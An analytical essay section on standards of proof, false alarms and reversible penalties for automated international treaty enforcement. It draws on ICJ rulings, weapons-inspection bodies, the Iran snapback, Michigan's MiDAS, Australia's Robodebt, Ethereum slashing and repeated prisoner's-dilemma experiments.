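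Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and the Court will infer that intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The six dissenting judges thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the army's conduct, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The majority was "fully convinced" of the intent, but found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged. Milanovic's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the majority as more flexible about evidence than the Court was in earlier cases, while formally keeping the old standard. The fifteen judges had the same evidence and used the same words for their standard, but disagreed about the result. A machine would apply its threshold more consistently, but its designers would first have to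 choose between the majority's and the dissenters' readings of the standard.

The judgment also dealt with findings by a UN fact-finding mission that had applied a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe" that abuses took place. EJIL: Talk! reports that the Court therefore used these findings with some caution, although it considered the mission's methods rigorous. The Court gave considerable weight to evidence that a second UN body had collected to the criminal standard. An enforcer that took in findings from several organisations would similarly need to discount those made under lower standards, or it could treat a "reasonable grounds" finding as certain.

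Two bodies ruled in 2025 on the missile that destroyed Flight MH17 over Ukraine. One was the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), on which 36 governments sit. According to ICAO, the Council agreed in May that the claims by Australia and the Netherlands against Russia were well founded "in fact and in law", a phrase that does not specify a degree of certainty. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September, the American Society of International Law reported. Russia argued that the Council had relied on "fabricated evidence" from Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025).

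The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) reports that the court also held Russia responsible in July. The court usually requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which strong and consistent inferences can satisfy. The judges did not need to decide exactly who had fired the missile, because they held Russia responsible for both its own forces and the separatists. ASIL notes that they found Russia had effective control over the two separatist "republics". The stricter test from the Nicaragua case would have required proof that Russia controlled the operation itself. An automated enforcer could therefore blame or clear Russia on the same evidence, depending on which attribution rule its designers chose.

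### How weapons treaties reach a finding

The bodies that oversee weapons treaties often accept less certainty than the ICJ requires. Since 2019 a team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has investigated who used chemical weapons in Syria. It names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that party was responsible, a standard common among UN fact-finding missions. Roughly, the evidence has to satisfy a reasonable and prudent observer, even if some doubt remains.

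In 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. It also investigated claims that the attack was staged and found no concrete information to support them. The team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. Member states decide what to do with its reports. In April 2021, after earlier reports, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The penalty was mild and reversible, which makes a lower standard of proof easier to defend.

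The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no stated standard of proof. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors for a vote. In 2011 the agency assessed that a Syrian building Israel had destroyed in 2007 was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance. American intelligence agencies use "very likely" for probabilities of 80% to 95%, but the IAEA gave no figure. Strong evidence does not guarantee a finding. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance.

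The Board can also act when the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, which comes close to making the state prove its innocence. The Board used this ground against Iran in June 2025, along with Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material. An enforcer could adopt a similar rule, but it should record the breach as a failure to cooperate and apply a smaller penalty. Treating the breach as proof of a weapons programme would repeat the mistake made at Kumchang-ri, where the suspected tunnels were empty.

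### "Credible evidence" in the draft superintelligence treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains evidence rules for a ban on superintelligence. An international agency could inspect a suspected site on "credible information" if a majority of its 15-member Executive Council agreed. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

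A state could take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone was violating the treaty by developing superintelligence, or was about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try measures such as sanctions.

The draft does not define "credible evidence" or "credible information", so it is unclear whether the first is a higher standard than the second, or by how much. A single state could judge the evidence and attack without a prior vote. It would have to publish its purpose and targets but not its evidence, and the Council would review the action only afterwards. The draft also provides that unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The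 ICJ infers an unlawful aim only when nothing else reasonably explains the conduct. Under the draft, an error about the size of a training run could also lead to a false conclusion about the developer's aim. A company whose chips ran less efficiently than inspectors assumed could appear to have exceeded the limits and to have aimed to create superintelligence.

Its supporters can answer that waiting for conclusive proof would be reckless if a miss could kill everyone. If missing a real project were 100 times as bad as attacking an innocent one, weighing the two harms would justify an attack when the probability of a real project was only about 1%. But at that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 attacks could hit innocent targets, and some of the victims might have nuclear weapons. The possibility of war makes a mistaken attack worse, so the threshold should be higher. The annotated draft is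 presented as illustrative, and its writers acknowledge that they are not experts in international law.

Scher and colleagues would begin with only the United States and China on the Council. If either accused the other, the accuser and the accused would be the only members to judge the evidence.

### Turning words into percentages

No international court has attached a percentage to its standard of proof, but some national judges have. In a 1978 case, Judge Jack Weinstein published estimates from judges on the federal court in Brooklyn. The judges put "clear and convincing" evidence between 60% and 75%, and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" between 76% and 95%. Some would not give a figure for every standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction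 is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it implies a threshold of about 91%.

In the earlier test-ban example, the enforcer wrongly flagged 1 innocent event in 10,000, and an alarm left only about a 3% chance that a secret test had taken place. The table gives the likelihood ratio that further evidence would need to raise that chance to such percentages.

| Required probability of a breach | Wrong penalties per 100 imposed at exactly that probability | Likelihood ratio needed from further evidence | How much worse a wrong penalty must be than a miss to justify this threshold |
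|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 54 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 10 | about 330 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1 | about 3,600 | 99 times |

A xenon detection with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability only to about 8%. An alarm from a second, equally good sensor would meet even the 99% threshold if the two sensors' errors were independent, but would leave the probability near 20% if they shared a tenth of their false alarms.

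### Why a percentage may not amount to proof

Many lawyers doubt that courts calculate probabilities. The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that judges and juries compare each side's explanation and choose the more plausible one, and that in criminal cases they ask whether any plausible explanation is consistent with innocence. This resembles the ICJ's approach in the Myanmar case. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that alternative rules out genocidal intent. The second test matters because an army can intend both to drive a people out and to destroy it.

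Software can also compare explanations, as NET-VISA does when it weighs a real event against chance noise, but only those its designers have given it. Nobody in 1981 would have listed honeybee droppings as a possible cause of yellow rain. An enforcer could partly guard against this by not acting when none of its explanations fits the data well, and by letting the accused add a new one.

An enforcer should apply its threshold to the complete charge, including attribution, because each part can meet the threshold when the whole does not. Suppose an enforcer is 90% sure of each of three claims: that an explosion was nuclear, that it happened in Norland and that Norland's government was behind it. If these doubts are independent, the whole accusation is only about 73% likely to be true.

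A high probability of guilt may also rest on little evidence about the particular state. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random probably had not paid, yet it would seem wrong for a court to make that person pay on those numbers alone. Similarly, chip sales might show that 19 of the 20 members of an alliance had exceeded a treaty's limit, without revealing which one had complied. Each member would then be 95% likely to be guilty, and an enforcer with a 90% threshold would punish all 20, including the one that had complied.

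This enforcer is wrong only once in 20 cases and may be more accurate than many courts, but its penalty gave the innocent member no reason to comply, because that member would have suffered the same penalty whatever it did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a similar argument about statistical evidence in 2012. Designers can avoid the problem by requiring, as well as a high overall probability, evidence about the accused state itself that would have been unlikely if that state had complied.

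Rivals who assume different base rates of cheating will also draw different probabilities from the same alarm. A treaty could avoid naming a base rate by setting a minimum likelihood ratio instead. The parties would then argue only about the sensors, which they can test. Choosing that minimum still requires a judgement about how common cheating is, but the parties might agree on a number more easily if they didn't have to state the base rate it implied.

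Finally, an accused state has to be able to answer the evidence against it, but governments often refuse to reveal how they obtained their evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. European judges have been stricter about asset freezes, which closely resemble the penalty on Norland. In 2001 the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism. In 2013 its highest court held that the authorities had to give Kadi reasons specific enough to answer, and that evidence had to support at least one of them. Judges could look at secret material that Kadi could not see, but they had to take into account that he had been unable to challenge it.

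A model's output is also hard to rebut because the accused cannot question a score of 98% as it would a witness. The accused needs the signed sensor data so that its own experts can analyse it and perhaps reach a different result, as NORSAR did over Novaya Zemlya. It also needs a chance to test the model. If an accuser withholds the material behind an alarm from the accused, even under secure conditions, the enforcer could use that material to request an inspection but not to impose a penalty.

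### Who answers for a mistake

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that an injured state takes to bring a wrongdoing state back into compliance. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. In its commentary, the Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if the other state turns out to have done nothing wrong. An honest belief in the breach is no defence. The state that froze Norland's reserves would itself have broken international law, however good its evidence looked at the time.

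The law on self-defence is more contested. Some lawyers would excuse a state that reasonably but wrongly believed it was under attack, as many national laws excuse individuals. They argue that a government with minutes to decide cannot investigate and should not have to choose between breaking the law and risking destruction. Others object that this excuse would make it lawful to attack an innocent state and would help governments that invent pretexts, as Germany did at Gleiwitz. The Oil Platforms judgment supports the stricter view, because the Court called the requirement that force be necessary "strict and objective". The Commission's commentary also treats self-defence and countermeasures alike on this point.

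Practice on mistaken attacks has been inconsistent. The United States described the Vincennes's attack on Iran Air Flight 655 as self-defence. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal responsibility. In the MH17 case, the European Court of Human Rights thought that whoever fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but still held Russia responsible.

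A government that automates enforcement has a weak claim to leniency on either view. Freezing reserves can usually wait, so the argument from urgency seldom applies. If the government switches on a machine with a known false alarm rate of 5% a year, it also cannot call the resulting mistakes unexpected. Whether it acted reasonably would depend on its decision to use the machine, not on what the machine detected that day.

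If one state ran the enforcer, its penalties would generally count as that state's own acts, because a government cannot escape responsibility under international law by delegating a decision to a machine. If an international organisation ran it, normally only the organisation would be responsible, unless its members had accepted responsibility or taken part in the wrong. Norland might then have nowhere to sue, because only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts.

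The parties could also agree to the penalties in advance. A penalty within the terms of that agreement would not be a countermeasure, and Norland might have consented to penalties for mistaken findings as well as correct ones. The draft superintelligence treaty partly does this by having its members promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions. The Council could respond if it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, but the responses listed in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies do not include compensation. A state that had kept the treaty could therefore lose a data centre to a mistaken action based on credible evidence, and would have given up its right to respond with sanctions. The ordinary rule on countermeasures puts the risk of a mistake on the state that acts, which gives it a reason to check its evidence first.

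## What happened where penalties were applied automatically

A penalty is automatic when finding a violation and punishing it are a single step. No machine has yet penalised a state, but the UN has used something close to an automatic penalty against Iran, two governments have used automatic penalties against people who claimed benefits, and some computer networks impose them on their own members.

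### The snapback on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions in the Security Council. Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), solved this by reversing the vote:

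1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

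A veto therefore helped the accuser, because Britain or France could have used one to restore the sanctions alone, even if every other member had voted to keep them lifted. No neutral body had to find a breach first. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved, but Britain's representative argued in 2025 that a notification was "all that is required", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

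Britain, France and Germany (the E3) used the procedure on 28 August 2025. The E3 (2025) wrote that their belief rested on "clear factual evidence". Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) recounts that they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

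The case reveals little about false positives, because inspectors had documented the enrichment for years. Iran denied any breach but objected mainly on legal grounds, arguing that the E3 had themselves broken the deal and bypassed its dispute procedure. Russia's representative said that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) still called the notification legally void in August 2026.

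Even an automatic sanction has no effect until governments freeze assets and stop shipments. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, but most of the Council dismissed the attempt because the country had left the deal two years earlier, and no UN sanctions returned in practice. In 2026 most Council members considered the sanctions to be in force, while Russia and China did not. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair, and the two countries had apparently blocked updates to its list of sanctioned people and companies. On 17 September they vetoed another year for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that the panel had existed for a year without any members.

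The snapback automated only the penalty, whereas an automated enforcer would also decide whether a violation had occurred. The complaining state could also stop the snapback within the 30 days by reporting that the issue had been resolved, a safeguard that an automated enforcer might lack.

### Michigan's fraud software

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that both accused people of fraud and penalised them. According to Bridge Michigan, it was "designed to operate without human oversight".

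A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of MiDAS's rules in a 2019 ruling. The system looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, sometimes after spreading a worker's earnings evenly over several months. It then sent the claimant an online questionnaire and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an account they no longer used. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

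Michigan's auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure alone could exaggerate the problem, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who do not. But Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported a 93% error rate and more than 20,000 wrongful accusations. The 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong, not the false alarm rate. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015.

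A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many could not appeal in time. The automated findings had stopped in August 2015, after almost two years. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state fought the case until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The Ford School calculates that the plaintiffs will receive more than the agency took from them, but nearly nine years after they sued. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some of the wrongly accused did not qualify, because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken their money.

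MiDAS is the closest of these examples to an automated treaty enforcer, because the same software detected the supposed violation, judged it and started the penalty. It also treated a failure to reply as guilt, as a treaty enforcer would if it counted every missing sensor reading as a breach.

### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared while receiving benefits.

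A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and correctly declare no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Averaging would assign the student A$500 in every fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden A$6,500. An expert witness to the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without regular full-time hours. In this example the tax records are accurate, and the averaging rule causes the entire error.

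The Australian government raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people, according to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. People had to show that a debt was wrong, and some debts concerned income from as far back as 2010.

Nobody established what share of the debts was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, records that the government eventually reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. Some recipients may have been overpaid, but averaging could not identify them. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the inquiry's report, whose preface is reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

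The government was slow to correct the scheme even though the fault was public. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging when individuals appealed. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. According to The New Daily (2023), the government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

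Robodebt demanded repayment, so it was not strictly a punishment, and it sent people a letter before it issued a debt. It still resembles an automated enforcer in that it treated a statistical estimate as proof against a particular person.

### Validators on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Operators called validators deposit its currency, ether, and vote on which new entries to accept. If a validator contradicts itself, the network automatically destroys part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, lists three offences punishable this way, including signing two different blocks of entries for the same position in the ledger.

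On 10 September 2025 the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. A maintenance mistake by Ankr had left a second copy of its validators running, according to the post-mortem by SSV Network (2025), whose software Ankr was using. The two copies cast conflicting votes. Ankr shut down its machines within half an hour of the first detection, but the network had already imposed the penalties. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put the loss for one validator at about 0.3 ether, or $1,300. It estimated that the total could exceed $52,000 if all 40 validators slashed that day had lost the same amount.

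Slashing cannot be appealed, and disconnecting a machine does not end the penalty. When a similar incident hit 20 validators run by the company Launchnodes on 11 October 2023, staff took the affected machines offline within ten minutes. Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023) reports that penalties still kept accumulating until 16 November.

The validators had broken the rule, so these were not false positives in the strict sense. The network penalized accidents as if they were attacks because it can detect contradictory messages but not the reason for them. States could accept such a rule for small penalties, but would be unlikely to accept one that treated an accidental release of nerve agent like a deliberate attack.

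The finding is unusually reliable because the offence consists entirely of signed messages. Nobody has to interpret sensor readings, and an outsider cannot frame a validator without stealing its key. Few treaty breaches are like this, but one might be a government signing two contradictory inventories of its AI chips and giving them to different inspectors.

### A bet on the weather in Paris

A self-executing contract is a program that moves money when a stated condition is met. If the condition concerns the outside world, the program depends on a data feed, and anyone who can alter the feed can trigger the payment.

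In April 2026 the betting site Polymarket settled bets on the temperature in Paris using readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. DL News reported that the station recorded a sudden rise and fall in temperature on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) reported that Polymarket's odds had implied less than a 1% chance of such a temperature, and that an unknown user won about $34,000.

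The French weather service, Météo-France, examined the station and filed a complaint alleging tampering, citing "physical findings" on one instrument. NPR (2026) reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause and that the trader then deleted the account. People online suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but police were still investigating and nobody had proved how it happened.

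If someone did heat the sensor, it was the same trick as spraying Norland's air sampler, and a digital signature would not have exposed it. Comparing the reading with one from another weather station in Paris would have exposed the spike before any money moved. Polymarket gives users a short time to dispute a result, but a dispute is of little use if the contract depends only on what the station recorded. The case resembles treaty enforcement in the way the data triggered the payment, though losing a bet is not a punishment.

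### Who had to prove the mistake

| Penalty | Who had to overturn it | Could it be paused? | Was anyone tracking wrong findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | Iran's supporters, who needed nine votes and no veto | Yes, within 30 days | No, though inspectors reported on the uranium |
| MiDAS | The accused, often without proper notice | Only by appealing in time | Not until the 2016 audit |
| Robodebt | The accused, sometimes with records years old | Tribunals could cancel single debts | No, despite repeated tribunal rulings |
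| Ethereum slashing | Nobody could | No | Operators investigate afterwards |
| Paris weather bets | The losing side | Briefly, before payment | Weather watchers noticed afterwards |

In Michigan and Australia, the organisation that made the accusations also received the money. Michigan had introduced MiDAS partly to raise revenue, so a wrong accusation appeared as a gain in its accounts until someone appealed. A treaty enforcer whose fines went to the accusing states would create the same incentive to make accusations.

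The appeals also gave both governments an early warning. If nearly every appeal succeeds, something is probably wrong with the rule, and a monthly count of successful appeals would have shown this well before a court or an auditor did. An enforcer could suspend itself when too many of its findings fail on appeal. But this check only works with enough cases, which is where the comparison with states is weakest.

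### Why states are different

MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people, so its error rate was easy to measure once someone checked. An automated treaty enforcer might penalise only one state every five years. Even if half its findings were wrong, there would be a one in eight chance that its first three were all correct, which would give it a perfect record after 15 years.

Individual claimants were also too weak to make the authorities listen. A state has diplomats, lawyers and journalists, and would object immediately. But a guilty state would usually object just as loudly, so its protest would be weak evidence that the finding was wrong. The thousands of similar complaints in Michigan were stronger evidence, because the claimants had no reason to coordinate a lie about their notices.

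States can also retaliate. Resolution 2231 recorded Iran's warning that it would stop carrying out the nuclear deal if sanctions returned. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that when they did, Iran said it would suspend an arrangement, made with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier, for restarting cooperation with inspectors. Unlike a Michigan claimant, who could not switch off MiDAS's data, a penalized state can therefore deny the enforcer the access it needs to find out whether the penalty was justified.

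Some states have more of this power than others. Russia and China could obstruct the sanctions on Iran, but a small state with no ally on the Council might have little more protection from a mistaken finding than the people MiDAS accused.

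## Graduated, reversible and compensable sanctions

People wrongly accused by Michigan's software waited years to get their money back. An automated enforcer's mistakes would do less harm if its penalties were graduated, reversible and compensable. A graduated penalty starts small and grows only as the evidence gets stronger or the breach continues. A reversible penalty stops doing harm once the enforcer withdraws it. A compensable penalty causes losses that money can make up for.

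A penalty can be graduated, reversible or compensable without being all three. Ethereum's slashing may take only a small sum, but nobody can get it back. If an enforcer froze Norland's reserves for a year and then released them without interest, the penalty would be reversible but uncompensated.

Even an extra inspection can do lasting harm, because a state cannot take back what inspectors learn. In *Proving the Negative*, an article about AI agreements, Daley (2026) warns that monitoring a data centre could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

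The table lists common measures roughly from the mildest to the harshest:

| Measure | Can it start small? | Can the enforcer undo it? | Can money make up for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | Yes | Mostly, except for exposed secrets | Yes for the cost, no for the secrets |
| Suspended benefits | Yes, one benefit at a time | Yes | Mostly |
| Tariffs | Yes, by a percentage point | Yes, but lost customers may not return | Mostly, if the money reaches the right companies |
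| Frozen assets | Yes, by amount | Yes, if nobody spends the money | Yes for lost interest, only partly for a currency crisis |
| Disabled equipment | Yes, machine by machine | Yes for a software lock, no for wrecked hardware | Yes for the machines, often not for lost time |
| Physical attack | Hardly | No | Yes for buildings, no for deaths |

Suspended benefits are the easiest to reverse, although inspections are milder.

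### Why some punishment may be needed when nobody has cheated

If deterrence stops every violation, every alarm is false, so even a mild penalty falls on a state that complied. Companies that secretly fix prices have a similar problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how such a cartel could police itself.

The members of a cartel agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Each company sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a fall in price means that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. In one economic model of this problem, the companies hold back production as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they all produce more for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to the agreement. If the period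 is long enough, no company gains by cheating, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The companies know this, but cheating would become profitable again if they stopped having price wars.

Suspending a treaty's benefits for a fixed time could deter cheating without letting one false alarm end the treaty. Suppose two states each gain 1 a month from a treaty, and either could gain an extra 2.5 by cheating secretly for a month. A monitor raises an alarm in 80% of months with cheating and 1% of months without, and each alarm suspends the benefits for both states. Cheating therefore raises the chance of suspension by 79 percentage points. If suspensions last three months, a cheating state would lose less than 2.4 on average, which is less than it gains. If they last four months, it would lose about 3, which is enough to deter it. False alarms would then suspend the benefits of two compliant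 states for about 4 months in every 104. A permanent suspension would also deter cheating, but the first false alarm would end the treaty, after about eight years on average.

A shared suspension takes the benefits away from both sides, so nobody has to name a culprit, which would suit an event like the Vela flash. The companies also don't need a machine to force them into a price war, since a company that stayed out alone would only lose sales. But a shared suspension harms every compliant member, and a state that wanted the treaty to fail could trigger one with a few forged alarms.

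### How one false alarm can start a feud

In Green and Porter's model, price wars end after a set period. If penalties have no agreed end, two machines can keep punishing each other long after the original mistake.

Suppose Norland and a rival each run an enforcer that follows tit-for-tat, which means complying at first and then copying what the other side did in the previous round. Both comply in round 1, but the rival's monitor wrongly reports that Norland did not:

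| Round | Rival's machine | Norland's machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies, but records a false alarm | Complies |
| 2 | Punishes Norland for round 1 | Complies |
| 3 | Complies | Punishes the rival for round 2 |
| 4 | Punishes Norland for round 3 | Complies |
| 5 | Complies | Punishes the rival for round 4 |

The two machines would take turns punishing each other indefinitely. If Norland's monitor also raised a false alarm in round 3, both machines would punish in round 4 and every later round until another error broke the pattern.

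Tit-for-tat became famous in the 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times with its 63 original programs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate version with rules for escaping alternating retaliation won 31%. They also found that the original mix of opponents had favoured tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known programs did well against more varied opponents or when moves sometimes went wrong.

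Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared remedies for such errors in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generous tit-for-tat, which lets some apparent breaches go unpunished, did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts a penalty provoked by its own mistake without retaliating, restored cooperation even faster. Pavlov, which changes its behaviour whenever the last round went badly, did not perform reliably.

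In the example, if each machine ignored one apparent breach in three, the feud would end after two penalties on average. But a real violation would also go unpunished one time in three.

Contrition is harder to apply to a false alarm. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which the player who made the error can recognize. Here, Norland did nothing wrong and the rival doesn't know that its monitor failed, so neither has a reason to back down. If an inspection exposed the false alarm, the rival would have a reason to do so. It could then accept Norland's penalty without retaliating, or pay compensation so that Norland had no reason to impose a penalty.

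### How people behave when records are unreliable

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people deal with errors. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another round with the same partner. In the main versions, the computer had a 1 in 8 chance of reversing each choice. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had chosen.

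When cooperation was valuable enough to sustain, players continued to cooperate after their partner's first defection in 63% to 67% of cases, compared with 42% in a version without errors. Many players told the researchers they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

This patience usually paid. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many players used each strategy and then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix:

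| Strategy | Expected points when helping a partner is worth 4 times its cost | Expected points when it is worth 1.5 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Punish after two defections in a row | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.0 | 2.4 |
| Never forgive a defection | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 | 3.7 |

Leniency works only if both sides gain enough from cooperating. It is also open to abuse, because a player who defects every other round never triggers a rule that requires two defections in a row. An enforcer with a similar rule should therefore count alarms over a longer period. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

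A second experiment is less encouraging for mild penalties. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, put 339 students in Sydney into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student received 20 tokens and either kept them or gave them all to the group, which earned each member 10 points. If a student gave, there was a 10% chance that the public record showed the student had kept the tokens.

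In some versions, students could then pay to punish each other. Each point spent took away 3 points under mild punishment, up to what the victim had earned that round, and 6 points without a limit under severe punishment. Average profits per round, after the cost of punishing, were:

| Punishment available | Accurate records | Unreliable records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Mild | 23.7 | 19.1 |
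| Severe | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With unreliable records, mild punishment raised average contributions from 4.0 to 9.6 tokens, but students kept punishing each other throughout the game, which used up the gains. Students punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Severe punishment raised contributions to 16.0 tokens, enough to offset its cost. When Ambrus and Greiner compared group averages, the difference between mild and severe punishment was statistically significant, but the fall from 22.0 to 19.1 was not.

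The students each acted alone on a single unreliable record that nobody had checked. In a later experiment, reported in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found that letting groups decide on punishment by majority vote led to more cooperation and higher earnings, even with unreliable records. Voting seemed to work mainly by preventing spiteful punishment. One shared enforcer could offer the same advantage over separate national ones.

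These experiments are weak evidence about how states would behave. The students played for about $20 to $30 with anonymous partners of equal power, and they knew the exact error rate. They could not negotiate, inspect or leave. Unlike the students, a government has to answer to voters or generals who may demand a response to an insult. The results do show that a strategy can work with accurate records but fail with slightly unreliable ones, and that wrongly punishing people can make them cooperate less. The size of these effects among states is unknown.

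### What the law already requires

The law on countermeasures has features similar to the three properties. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, a state may use them only to make the responsible state stop its breach and repair the harm, not to punish it. They must be proportionate and "as far as possible reversible", and they may target only the responsible state. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, and end them once the responsible state has complied and made amends.

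The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) describes reversible countermeasures as those that leave room for "the resumption of performance" of the suspended obligations. Freezing Norland's reserves can meet this test, because the enforcer can release them. Wrecking its centrifuges would be much harder to justify, and a military strike can't be a countermeasure, because countermeasures may not involve force.

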